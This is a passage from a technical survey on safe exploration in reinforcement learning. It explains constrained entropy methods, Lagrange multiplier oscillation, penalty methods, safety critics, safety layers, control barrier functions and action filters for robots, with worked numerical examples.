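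If the designer knew that ω should be 1.56, the agent could subtract 1.56 times the cost. But the right weight depends on the layout, as it did for the earlier penalty per hazard step. If the hazard covered 40% of the floor, a weight of 1.56 would let the robot spend 12% of its time there. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this objection to fixed penalties in deep learning generally. In one search they describe, it took seven full training runs to find a weight that met a constraint on the size of a neural network. A robot that learns on real hardware would have to enter the hazard again in each of those runs.

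They also show that in some problems no fixed weight works. Suppose x lies between 0 and π/2, and we want to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. But for any weight w, the minimum of cos x + w · sin x is at one end of the range. x = π/2 breaks the constraint, while x = 0 satisfies it but raises cos x to 1. The floor example avoids this problem because entropy is concave in ρ, but a neural network's policy is not a concave function of its parameters.

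### Constrained Entropy Maximization

Yang and Spaan's algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), adjusts the weight ω during training. It is model-free and starts with a random policy, an initial ω and an empty memory. In each round, the agent runs its policy for a batch of episodes and records every state, action and cost.

The program then updates the weight, which plays the role of the multiplier:

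ω ← max( 0, ω + η · (C − d) )

Here C is the average undiscounted total cost per episode in the batch, and η is a learning rate. The weight rises while the agent is over budget, falls while it is under budget, and never becomes negative. Because C is the cost of a whole episode rather than a single step, the weight equivalent to 1.56 in the table is 0.00156.

Next, the program changes the policy to reduce the loss

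−Ĥ + ω · (change in discounted cost)

Ĥ is MEPOL's reweighted nearest-neighbour estimate of the entropy. The cost term uses the same recorded data to compare the discounted cost that follows each action with the average for that state, and gives more weight to actions the new policy would take more often. As in MEPOL, a trust region limits how far the policy can move before the agent collects new data.

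Yang and Spaan argue that budgets should not be discounted, but they discount the cost in the policy's loss because the total cost of a long episode varies so much by chance that its gradient makes training unstable. They prove that if an increasing function of the excess cost replaces the excess in the loss, the same policy still solves the problem, with a rescaled weight. The discounted cost, averaged over all visited states, is approximately such a function if episodes are much longer than 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this average is about a tenth of the total cost, so the weight has to be ten times as large. A hazard step late in the episode still counts because it adds to the discounted cost of the hundred or so states before it. The multiplier always follows the undiscounted total.

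CEM's early policies exceed the budget because the multiplier increases only after a batch has gone over it. Suppose ω starts at zero, the budget is 50 and the learning rate η is one millionth. Even if the policy adapted perfectly to each new weight, the robot would need about 30 batches to reduce its time in the hazard from 20% to 6%. A higher learning rate would shorten this period but could make the multiplier overshoot. Yang and Spaan report that CEM satisfies the constraint only by the end of training.

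They tested the algorithm in five simulated environments, with ten runs in each:

| Environment | State dimensions | What costs 1 per unsafe step |
|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | Entering a hazard in the middle of the floor |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far to the left |
| CartPole | 4 | Moving the cart out of its permitted region |
| PointGoal | 36 | Touching hazards or a vase |
| CarButton | 56 | Pressing the wrong button, or touching fixed hazards or moving obstacles |

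CEM was compared with MEPOL, which ignores cost, and with two versions of soft actor-critic that had a cost constraint. One of these maximised only policy entropy, while the other also received a nearest-neighbour bonus. MEPOL explored very well in every environment but broke the constraint. Both versions of soft actor-critic became safe, but they explored reasonably well only in MountainCar and CartPole, and not in the other three environments. Only CEM ended with both good exploration and an acceptable cost.

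Heat maps support this result in the three smaller environments. MEPOL covered the unsafe areas, soft actor-critic left much of the safe area empty, and CEM filled the safe area. The evidence for 36 and 56 dimensions is weaker because Yang and Spaan measured exploration with the same kind of entropy estimate that the agent was maximising, and such estimates are unreliable in so many dimensions. They say that harder problems will require a more compact description of the state.

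Another experiment tested whether the exploration policy helps an agent learn a real task. In PointGoal and CarButton, a new agent learned to reach a goal or press a button, guided by a previously trained policy. The program pulled the learner's behavior towards the guide's more or less strongly depending on how safe the learner was, and let the guide take over when the learner began to act unsafely. With CEM's policy as the guide, the learner quickly earned high rewards while staying safe. With the cautious soft actor-critic policy, it was very safe but earned less than an agent without a guide. With MEPOL's policy, it quickly earned high rewards but was not clearly safer than an agent without a guide.

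Yang and Spaan switched off the handover for MEPOL's unsafe policy in this comparison, which may explain part of the difference in safety. The reported costs are also counted only from the start of the new task, so they exclude violations that occurred while the guide was learning to explore.

### Limits on individual states

A single budget controls the total time in danger but not where the agent spends it. Qin, Chen and Fan (2021), in *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead set a lower and an upper limit on the density of each state:

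ρ_min(s) ≤ ρ(s) ≤ ρ_max(s)

Here ρ is the discounted density of visits. A low upper limit on ρ keeps visits to a state rare, and a lower limit forces the agent to visit it. For the point robot, a designer could require a density of at least 1.1 outside the hazard and at most 0.25 inside it, and the best distribution for a budget of 50 would meet both limits. The designer has to choose limits that some policy can meet. For example, a lower limit on a part of the floor that the robot cannot reach would make the problem unsolvable.

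Each state then has two multipliers, which change its reward to

r(s, a) + σ₋(s) − σ₊(s)

The program raises the multiplier σ₋ where visits are too rare and the multiplier σ₊ where they are too frequent. Between these updates, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. In continuous spaces, the program estimates the density of visits with kernels, updates the multipliers at sampled states and interpolates their values elsewhere. An ordinary cost budget is a special case that limits a weighted sum of the densities.

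Qin and colleagues tested the density method on simulated electric vehicles in Manhattan, with 137 charging stations. The vehicles had to keep their batteries charged without crowding any station. The density method kept every station within its limit, while three methods with ordinary cost constraints did not. In another task, a drone had to spray each of five fields with between a minimum and a maximum amount of pesticide, and the density method treated the largest share of the area correctly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge occasional violations early in training.

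They also prove that if each policy update comes within ε of the best possible, the multipliers settle within a distance proportional to √ε of their ideal values. Halving this distance therefore requires reducing ε to a quarter. Yang and Spaan use this result for CEM. But a few gradient steps on a neural network may not come close to the best policy for the current weight, and Wolf and colleagues describe CEM as a heuristic with no guarantee of global convergence.

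A network can also learn a multiplier for every state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network can generalise too far and penalise safe areas near a hazard. This could keep the point robot out of the 0.1-wide strip of safe floor between the hazard and the right-hand wall.

Coverage can also be a constraint instead of the objective. In *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues let the designer specify a set of acceptable outcomes. In their grid world, a route had to be short enough, the probability of hitting a rock had to stay below a threshold, and the distribution of visits had to be close to even. This suits a designer who knows how much coverage is enough, since the agent has no reason to use more of its safety budget once it reaches that level. The method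 produces a mixture of policies, as Hazan and colleagues' method does.

### Why multipliers oscillate

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the budget. It is therefore at its highest when the cost falls back to the budget, and it then pushes the cost much lower than necessary. The multiplier falls while the cost is below the budget, and by the time the cost returns to the budget, the multiplier is too small to hold it there.

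For example, suppose the budget is 50, and the multiplier rises by 0.025 for every unit of cost above the budget. A multiplier of 1 exactly offsets the effect of exploration on the cost, so the cost stays the same. Each round of training lowers the cost by 40 if the multiplier is 2 and raises it by 40 if the multiplier is 0. The agent starts with a multiplier of 1 and a cost of 90.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
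|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Multiplier after the round | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost with a faster response | 90 | 30 | 20 | 45 | 63 | 59 | 48 |

The cost repeats this six-round cycle forever. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain the cycle using control engineering. The multiplier is an integral controller, which responds only to accumulated error, so its swings lag about a quarter of a cycle behind those of the cost. They also note that convergence proofs had relied on updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

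The remedy adds a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. The last row of the table uses only the proportional term, adding 0.0125 to the multiplier for each unit of current excess, and the swings shrink by about 30% per round. In a Safety Gym task, the full controller damped swings that continued throughout training with an ordinary multiplier.

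The added terms also need tuning. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*'s documentation, setting the multiplier's learning rate too high causes oscillation, setting it too low slows convergence, and badly chosen proportional or derivative terms can also cause oscillation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that even the improved controller is fragile and rarely works equally well across tasks. They add an observer that estimates and corrects for changes in cost caused by noise and the changing policy. They report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average costs.

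Part of their method is a temporary budget that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly. If the cost starts at 200 and is not yet changing, the temporary budget is

50 + 150 · (1 + kt) · e^(−kt)

where t is training time and k sets the speed. It falls to 160 at kt = 1, 80 at kt = 3 and 56 at kt = 5. This prevents a sudden jump in the multiplier, but it also means that the agent exceeds the real budget by design for the first part of training. That is reasonable in a simulator and hard to justify on a machine that the extra cost could damage.

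### Why a good average is not enough

In the example above, the average cost over a full cycle is exactly 50, so the run fully satisfies a guarantee about the average even though a third of the policies cost 90. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this error cancellation, because a very cautious policy in one round offsets an unsafe one in another. They point out that driving too carefully in the next episode does not undo a crash into a wall.

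*Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known guarantee for constrained exploration with multipliers. It covers objectives that are concave in the occupancy measure, such as entropy. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier. After N rounds, the average shortfall in the objective and the average violation both shrink in proportion to N^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, an average error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 rounds and one of 0.01 takes about a million. Setting the algorithm's budget slightly below the real one can reduce the violation bound to zero. But Wolf and colleagues point out that, under these bounds, violations in some rounds can still be offset by caution in others.

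Ying and colleagues also assume that some policy stays below the budget by a positive margin. The ideal multiplier is then at most the difference in entropy between the best policy and this safer one, divided by the margin. If the point robot may spend 5% of its time in the hazard, a policy that covers only the safe floor has a margin of 0.05 and loses 0.13 in entropy. This limits the ideal multiplier to at most 2.6; its true value is 1.56. A designer who knows one safe policy can use this limit to keep the multiplier from growing too large. With a budget of zero, no policy has a margin, so the limit doesn't apply.

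An average over training rounds is also hard to turn into a single policy for the robot. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their behaviour. If one network steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, a network with their average weights may steer straight into it. The agent could store every policy and draw one at random for each episode, as Miryoosefi and colleagues do. For the six-round cycle, the expected cost would be 50, but in a third of episodes the robot would run a policy that costs 90.

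Engineers need a last-iterate guarantee, which applies to the final policy. Müller and colleagues obtain one by adding a little policy entropy to the objective and shrinking the multiplier slightly at every update, which damps the oscillation. They also prove that an agent learning in an unknown environment accumulates violations more slowly than it accumulates episodes, even when episodes under budget cannot offset those over it. The proofs cover only finite sets of states and actions, and the agent in the unknown environment uses a learned model and maximises an ordinary reward, not state entropy.

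### Penalising only the excess

Wolf and colleagues proposed a model-free method without a multiplier in April 2026. Their Policy Gradient Penalty method maximises

H(ρ) − β · ( max(0, excess) )²

where the excess is the amount by which the expected cost is over the budget and β is a fixed number. Unlike a fixed charge for every unit of cost, this penalty is zero whenever the agent is within its budget. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism.

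In each round, the agent runs a batch of episodes, and the program uses them to estimate the occupancy measure and the excess. It then gives each state and action a temporary pseudo-reward,

−ln ρ(s, a) − 2β · max(0, excess) · c(s, a)

and improves the policy with an ordinary policy gradient. The entropy here covers pairs of states and actions, not states alone. The factor 2β · max(0, excess) acts like a multiplier, but it depends only on the current excess and has no memory. It therefore drops to zero as soon as the cost is back within the budget, and the delay that causes oscillation in the example does not arise.

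The drawback is that the penalty applies only above the limit, so the best policy can still exceed it. On the square floor, with a limit of 5% of the time in the hazard, the best policy spends 9.4% of its time there for β = 10, 5.7% for β = 100 and 5.08% for β = 1,000. A designer can reduce the excess by choosing a large β or by setting the penalty's limit below the real one.

A large β slows learning because it makes the objective change so sharply near the limit that the program has to take smaller steps. In Wolf and colleagues' bound, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1 + β. The slowdown was milder in their tests on a grid world with dangerous holes, where training took about 2,200 rounds at β = 0.005, 5,000 at β = 1 and 10,000 at β = 100. Once β was large enough to enforce the constraint, increasing it further hardly changed the final entropy. The right size also depends on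 the units of cost. Wolf and colleagues needed a larger β when they reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2.

Their theorem is a last-iterate guarantee. To bring both the error in entropy and the expected violation down to ε, the agent needs about ε^(−6) episodes, split into about ε^(−2) rounds of ε^(−4) episodes each. Ignoring constants, that is a million episodes for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01. The bound also grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. Wolf and colleagues consider it pessimistic, and their grid-world agents learned with as few as eight episodes per round.

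The guarantee holds only for finite sets of states and actions. It also assumes a finite ideal multiplier, so it would not apply to the square floor with a budget of zero, even if the floor were divided into cells. It describes the policy at the end of training, so it does not limit violations during training.

For continuous control, the evidence is experimental. In SafeCartpole, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it upright to explore its full range of motion. The cost is how far the cart goes beyond 2 units from the centre. Wolf and colleagues estimated the density of visits by fitting a mixture of 16 Gaussians with maximum likelihood. They compared their method with Ying and colleagues' multiplier method over five runs. They saved the policy after each of the last 500 rounds of each run, which gave 2,500 policies per method.

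| Share of late policies | Penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.01 of satisfying the constraint | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Within 0.1 of satisfying the constraint | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Pole upright for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The penalty method was more reliable at both safety and exploration. If an engineer had stopped training with the multiplier method at an arbitrary point and used the latest policy, that policy would have exceeded the tighter tolerance almost half the time. However, the 2,500 policies come from only five runs, and policies from neighbouring rounds are very similar. The tolerance also applies to an average, so a cart that goes a full unit too far on 1% of its steps adds only about 0.01 to the cost.

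The baseline used an ordinary multiplier update, without the proportional and derivative terms that Stooke and colleagues added. The comparison therefore shows that a penalty can avoid the oscillation of a plain multiplier, but not that it would outperform a well-damped one.

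## How can violations be reduced or prevented while the agent is still learning?

Multipliers and penalties respond only after a batch of episodes has gone over budget, so the early policies in training are often unsafe. To prevent a violation, a program has to assess each action before the robot takes it, and the methods for doing this need different information. A safety critic needs only a signal that marks unsafe states, but it has to learn from violations. A learned correction needs a quantity that changes smoothly as the robot nears its limit, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. A barrier function or a rule about permitted actions has to be designed by someone who already knows where the danger is.

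### Safety critics and recovery policies

A safety critic estimates the discounted probability that the agent will violate the constraint after taking action a in state s. If an episode ends at the first violation, this risk is

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where c is 1 if state s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. An unsafe state has a risk of 1. In any other state, the risk is γ times the average risk one step later. A violation therefore first raises the estimate for the step before it, and later updates carry the increase back to earlier steps.

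The discount factor determines how early the warning comes. An action that leads to a certain violation k steps later has a risk of γ^k. If the program intervenes when the risk exceeds 0.3, it does so 5 steps before the violation with γ = 0.8 and 11 steps before it with γ = 0.9.

*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software toolkit, lets episodes continue after a violation but keeps the factor 1 − c, which stops the estimate from rising above 1. Without that factor, the estimate for a robot that stayed in the hazard forever would be 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99.

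*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) combined a safety critic with two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward and proposes an action. If the critic's risk estimate for that action is at or below a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a recovery policy, which learns to minimise the critic's estimate, chooses the action. The program updates both policies and the critic after every step.

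The critic cannot predict a danger that is missing from its data, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained it on recorded violations. For navigation tasks, they placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Collecting this data still involves violations, but engineers can stage them where they do little harm. In a task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling any, the agent learned from 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 turned out to be enough.

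An evaluation of Recovery RL compared it with five earlier methods that trained a single policy for both reward and safety, scoring each by its successes per violation. In six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it scored three times as high, though with only three runs per method.

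The recovery policy was the weak point. A model-free version worked well in the navigation tasks but much less well in the block tasks, where a version that planned with a learned model did better. In most tasks, violations occurred when the recovery policy was already in control, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to get the robot out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic's warnings could also be used to call a human supervisor.

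*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a critic, a recovery policy and a task policy in sequence. The critic trains until its estimates settle, then the recovery policy learns with −Q(s, a) as its reward, and then the task policy learns under the protection of both. This gives the recovery policy a fixed target, but nothing protects the agent while the critic is learning.

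### Why cost estimates tend to be too low

A threshold offers little protection if the critic underestimates the cost of an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) argues that such underestimates are a major cause of violations during training. An agent that is over its cost budget looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost, and that action is often one whose cost the critic has underestimated.

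Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates is 8 in three cases out of four and 12 in the fourth, so it averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. The critic then uses these low values to update its estimates for earlier states.

Gao and colleagues measured the critic's error by comparing its estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low for both a trust-region method and Stooke and colleagues' improved multiplier.

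*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. The method needs only a yes-or-no signal for failure, and the paper proves upper bounds on the probability of failure throughout training. However, overestimating risk also blocks some acceptable actions. Suppose the method blocks any action with an estimated risk above 0.3, and an ordinary critic estimates 0.25 for an action whose true risk is 0.35. Adding 0.1 to every estimate blocks this action, but it also blocks one whose risk the critic had correctly estimated at 0.22. The agent never tries the second action, so it collects no evidence that the action was acceptable.

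Gao and colleagues' method, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), instead raises the estimates mainly near states that have already proved unsafe. The program stores the states where the previous policy incurred a cost, after compressing them with a random linear map. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states, at distances l₁ to l₁₀, and computes an added cost

m(s) = √( Σⱼ ξ / (lⱼ² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

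The sum is a pseudo-count of visits to the dangerous states in memory. If all ten stored states coincide with the robot's position, m is √10, or 3.16. If they are all 0.1 away, m is 0.95, and if they are all 0.5 away, m is 0.20. An exploration bonus of 1/√N shrinks as visits accumulate, but this cost grows with the square root of the count, so it discourages the agent from returning to those states.

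The cost critic learns from c + βm, where c is the real cost and βm is an added cost. The program raises the weight β when the critic underestimates the costs of recent episodes and lowers it when the critic overestimates them. It also shrinks β as training goes on so that the added cost does not distort the final estimates.

Gao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the agent can exceed its budget after an update, but the limit is loose. With their settings, it includes a term of 1,400 · ε, where ε is the most that one step of the new policy can change the expected cost, on average, from any state. Even if ε is 0.1, this term is 140, while the budget in their experiments was 25.

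Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight tasks, training agents for 10 million steps with six runs per method. In four navigation tasks, MICE exceeded the budget less than the other methods, with similar or higher returns. In the other four, which had a speed limit, it reportedly kept to the constraint throughout training. A violation here means exceeding the average budget, so the agents could still take individual unsafe steps.

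Simply increasing the estimated cost did not work as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced m with a constant, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Training two critics and using the higher estimate reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

MICE cannot help the agent avoid a hazard it has never entered. Where unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, as in autonomous driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from recorded data. The method also relies on distances to nearest neighbours, which are less informative in high dimensions.

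### Correcting an action before the robot takes it

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a safety layer between the policy and the machine. The layer requires a safety signal, which is a measurable number, such as the temperature in a data centre, that must stay at or below a limit, and a log of single steps that records how actions changed the signal. Any controller can produce the log, including one that acts at random.

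A small neural network learns how sensitive the signal is to each part of the action. If z is the current signal and g(s) is the list of sensitivities, the predicted next signal is

z′ ≈ z + g(s) · a

The layer then looks for the action closest to the proposed one that keeps z′ at or below C. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the answer takes only a few arithmetic operations:

λ = max( 0, (z + g · a − C) / (g · g) )

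a_safe = a − λg

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which is 0.3 above the limit. Dividing 0.3 by 0.5² gives λ = 1.2, so the corrected action is 1 − 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, which brings the predicted signal down to 1. A proposed action of 0.3 would give 0.95, so the layer would not change it.

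With two action dimensions and sensitivities of (0.5, 0), a proposed action of (1, 1) becomes (0.4, 1). The layer slows movement towards the limit but leaves movement along it unchanged.

The network predicts the next safety signal but not the next state, so the agent is still model-free in the sense used here, although it contains a learned one-step model of the constraint. The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. A robot in a corner could break this assumption, though Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their tests.

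Predicting one step ahead is not enough for a machine with momentum, so Dalal and colleagues made their safety layer intervene some distance before the real limit. For a simulated spaceship in a corridor of width 1, this margin was 0.05 at each wall. With the same margin, a robot that needs 0.1 units to stop would still hit the wall.

Dalal and colleagues tested their safety layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship, using an algorithm that outputs a single action for each state. Over ten runs per task, agents with the safety layer had no violations. Agents that instead received penalties near the walls had violations in a significant share of episodes at all six penalty-zone widths tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target. The others kept hitting walls, which ended the episode and returned them to a place far from the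 target.

The published violation counts cover the test episode after each training episode. They exclude the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task that supplied the log. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary, which Dalal and colleagues compare to a plant where a backup controller takes over at a cautious limit, before anything breaks.

### What happens with only a yes-or-no cost

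*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave every method the same cost signal, which was 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. This removes the smooth signal that the safety layer was designed to use. The table shows the percentage of training steps that were unsafe, averaged over five runs.

| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Multiplier | Combined method |
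|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 20.0 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 42.2 | 39.4 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Point robot among hazards | 12.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 12.9 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Driving | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

On three of the six tasks, the safety layer barely reduced violations or slightly increased them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the layer's linear approximation and one-step horizon. They attribute Recovery RL's violations mainly to errors in the safety critic.

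The last column shows their own method, Unrolling Safety Layer. It first trains the policy with a penalty on predicted long-term cost above a limit. If the policy still proposes an action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, the program changes the action in up to 20 small steps, each in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest.

The method needs both the corrections and the penalty in training. On the speed-limit task, trained agents incurred a cost on 0.6% of steps with the full method, 5% without the corrections and 39% without the penalty. The corrections take time, but the program could still choose 400 actions a second, compared with 2,000 for the unconstrained agent.

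None of these methods eliminated violations during training. The lowest rate in the table, 0.6%, still amounts to about 3,000 unsafe steps in a run of 500,000.

### Control barrier functions

If a designer knows where the danger is, the agent does not have to find it by violating the constraint. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each position, positive where the robot is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. For the point robot, h could be the distance to the hazard. The filter then requires

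dh/dt ≥ −αh

The robot may therefore approach the edge no faster than α times its remaining distance. With α = 2 per second, a robot 0.5 units away may approach at up to 1 unit per second; at 0.1 units away, it may approach at up to 0.2 units per second. The distance can shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so in continuous time the robot never reaches the edge.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a barrier function in training in two ways. The first is a filter. If the proposed velocity is v and the slope of h is ∇h, a velocity that breaks the rule becomes

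v_safe = v + ∇h · (−αh − ∇h · v) / ‖∇h‖²

This is the same kind of correction as in the safety layer, but the designer supplies h and no network has to learn the sensitivities. If a robot is 0.1 units from the edge and its proposed action would drive it straight at the edge at 0.5 units per second, the correction slows it to 0.2 units per second.

The second is a reward term that penalises the policy for needing the filter:

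min( ∇h · v + αh, 0 ) + exp( −‖v − v_safe‖² / σ² ) − 1

In the example, the proposed velocity breaks the rule by 0.3, so the first part is −0.3. With σ = 0.5, the rest is also about −0.3, for a total of about −0.6. So the policy learns that its proposal was unsafe even though the filter prevented any harm.

A simulator advances time in steps, so the robot can overshoot slightly. Yang and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as the steps get shorter. Their proof assumes that the robot's velocity can be set directly, so it doesn't cover the full dynamics of a walking robot.

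Agents were trained to reach a goal among obstacles, then tested in 1,000 random layouts with and without the filter. A trial failed if the robot hit an obstacle or a wall.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Agents trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and without it they did worse than agents with no safety training. The reward term accounts for most of the success without a filter, since adding the filter during training raised that success by less than one percentage point. When the robot's velocity was randomly disturbed, the gap between the combined method and the reward term alone grew to about four points. The filter mainly helped during training, by preventing violations and speeding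 up learning.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands directed it into them. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot climbed steps 0.3 metres high, while a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on them. The demonstrations did not include success rates, and all the trial and error took place in simulation. A robot learning on real hardware would need the filter throughout, as well as accurate measurements of obstacle positions.

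### A rule for permitted actions

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general rule. The designer supplies a function that returns 1 if an action is permitted in a given state and 0 otherwise. The learner can propose any action, and a component called the Guardian replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one.

The program also ignores forbidden actions when it estimates future reward. Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 10 but forbidden, and the best permitted one is worth 6. With γ = 0.99, an ordinary update would estimate the discounted future reward as 9.9, although the agent can get only 5.94. Cai and colleagues prove that repeated updates with this restriction converge to a single correct set of values. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, with at least one permitted action in every state.

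The only tests of the method were on Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the median time before the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative, a learned classifier that blocks unsafe actions. The method did not prevent every violation counted in the tests.

Agents using the Guardian also visited more states, and spread their visits more evenly, than agents using the other safety methods. They explored almost as widely as an agent with no restrictions. Removing the restriction on value updates lowered the score in the game Qbert from 17,464 to 13,478. These results support separating the filter from the learner, but they do not show that the method works in continuous control. In a continuous action space, even finding the nearest permitted action can be difficult if the permitted actions form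 several separate regions.

### How filters change exploration

A filter can help an agent explore when violations end the episode, as it did in the spaceship tasks. But it also keeps the agent away from safe states near the boundary. On the square floor, a margin of 0.1 around the hazard puts another 21% of the floor out of reach, slightly more than the hazard itself covers. This margin lowers the highest possible state entropy from −0.22 to −0.53.

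A safety margin excludes a much larger share of the space in high dimensions, where most of the volume lies near the boundary. Dalal and colleagues kept a ball at least 0.1 from every wall of a three-dimensional unit cube, which left it 51% of the volume. The same margin in 36 dimensions would leave 0.03%.

Missing data near the boundary also bias a learned filter toward overestimating risk. A violation eventually corrects the critic when it underestimates a risk, but an overestimate may last indefinitely because the filter keeps the agent away. Recorded violations help because they provide data from both sides of the boundary. Varied actions in the data also help. Dalal and colleagues found that logs with one fixed action per episode gave more accurate predictions than logs with a new random action at each step, but produced a worse safety layer.

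An exploration bonus can also keep the agent proposing unsafe actions if the program counts the actions executed rather than those proposed. Suppose the point robot stands at the edge of its hazard and proposes to drive in 100 times, but the filter makes it stay put each time. The program has then counted 100 visits to "stay" and none to "drive in". With a bonus of 1/√N, where N includes the current visit, the bonus is about 0.1 for staying and 1 for driving in, so the agent keeps proposing to drive in. Counting proposed actions instead reverses the two bonuses.

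Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy on the action it proposed and what actually happened next. The policy can then learn that proposing a blocked action leads to a recovery move. Without this change, their agent rarely completed the block task. The safety critic still learns from the executed action, because it has to estimate that action's risk. The experiment supports the remedy, but did not test it on a task policy with an exploration bonus for unfamiliar states.

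The Guardian stores only the executed action. It excludes forbidden actions from its value updates but not from its policy update, so the learner may keep proposing them without new data to correct their estimated values. CBF-RL addresses this more directly by lowering the reward whenever a proposed action triggers the filter. The agent could still keep proposing such actions if an exploration bonus exceeded that penalty.

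A filter can also leave the robot stuck. Zhang and colleagues warn that a task policy and a recovery policy may work against each other near the boundary of the safe region. The task policy moves the robot forward, the recovery policy moves it back, and the episode ends without a violation or any progress.

Barrier functions can cause a similar standstill. If the goal lies directly behind an obstacle and the policy drives straight toward the goal, the filter only reduces the forward speed, so the robot never goes round the obstacle unless the policy adds some sideways movement. CBF-RL and Unrolling Safety Layer train the policy to propose safe actions, which leaves less for the filter to correct.

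Unrolling Safety Layer still involves a trade-off between safety and reward. On the task where a point robot moves among hazards, the method had the fewest violations, but its average return was 6.4, compared with 13.6 for the safety layer and 13.7 for the unconstrained agent.

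## What safety guarantees are possible, and what must be known beforehand?

A filter can block an action only if recorded violations or a designer's rule mark it as dangerous. Suppose the point robot has a button that it has never pressed. In world A the button opens a door to the rest of the floor, and in world B it burns out the motor. Everything the robot has seen is the same in both worlds, so any learning algorithm must press the button with the same probability in both. An algorithm that is certain not to burn out the motor in world B must therefore never press the button, which means it never opens the door in world A.

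More computation or a better novelty estimate does not help, because both rely on the same history. Pressing the button less often only delays both outcomes. If the robot presses it in 1% of episodes, it needs 100 episodes on average to find the door in world A, and in world B it has a 63% chance of destroying itself within 100 episodes.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore calls this kind of safe learning impossible without further assumptions. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls the problem ill-posed without some assumption about the machine.

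### Assumptions that rule out one of the worlds

Prior knowledge can take several forms:

- Smoothness rules out worlds in which a tiny change in state or action has a huge effect.
- A safe starting policy gives the robot something to do while it collects its first data.
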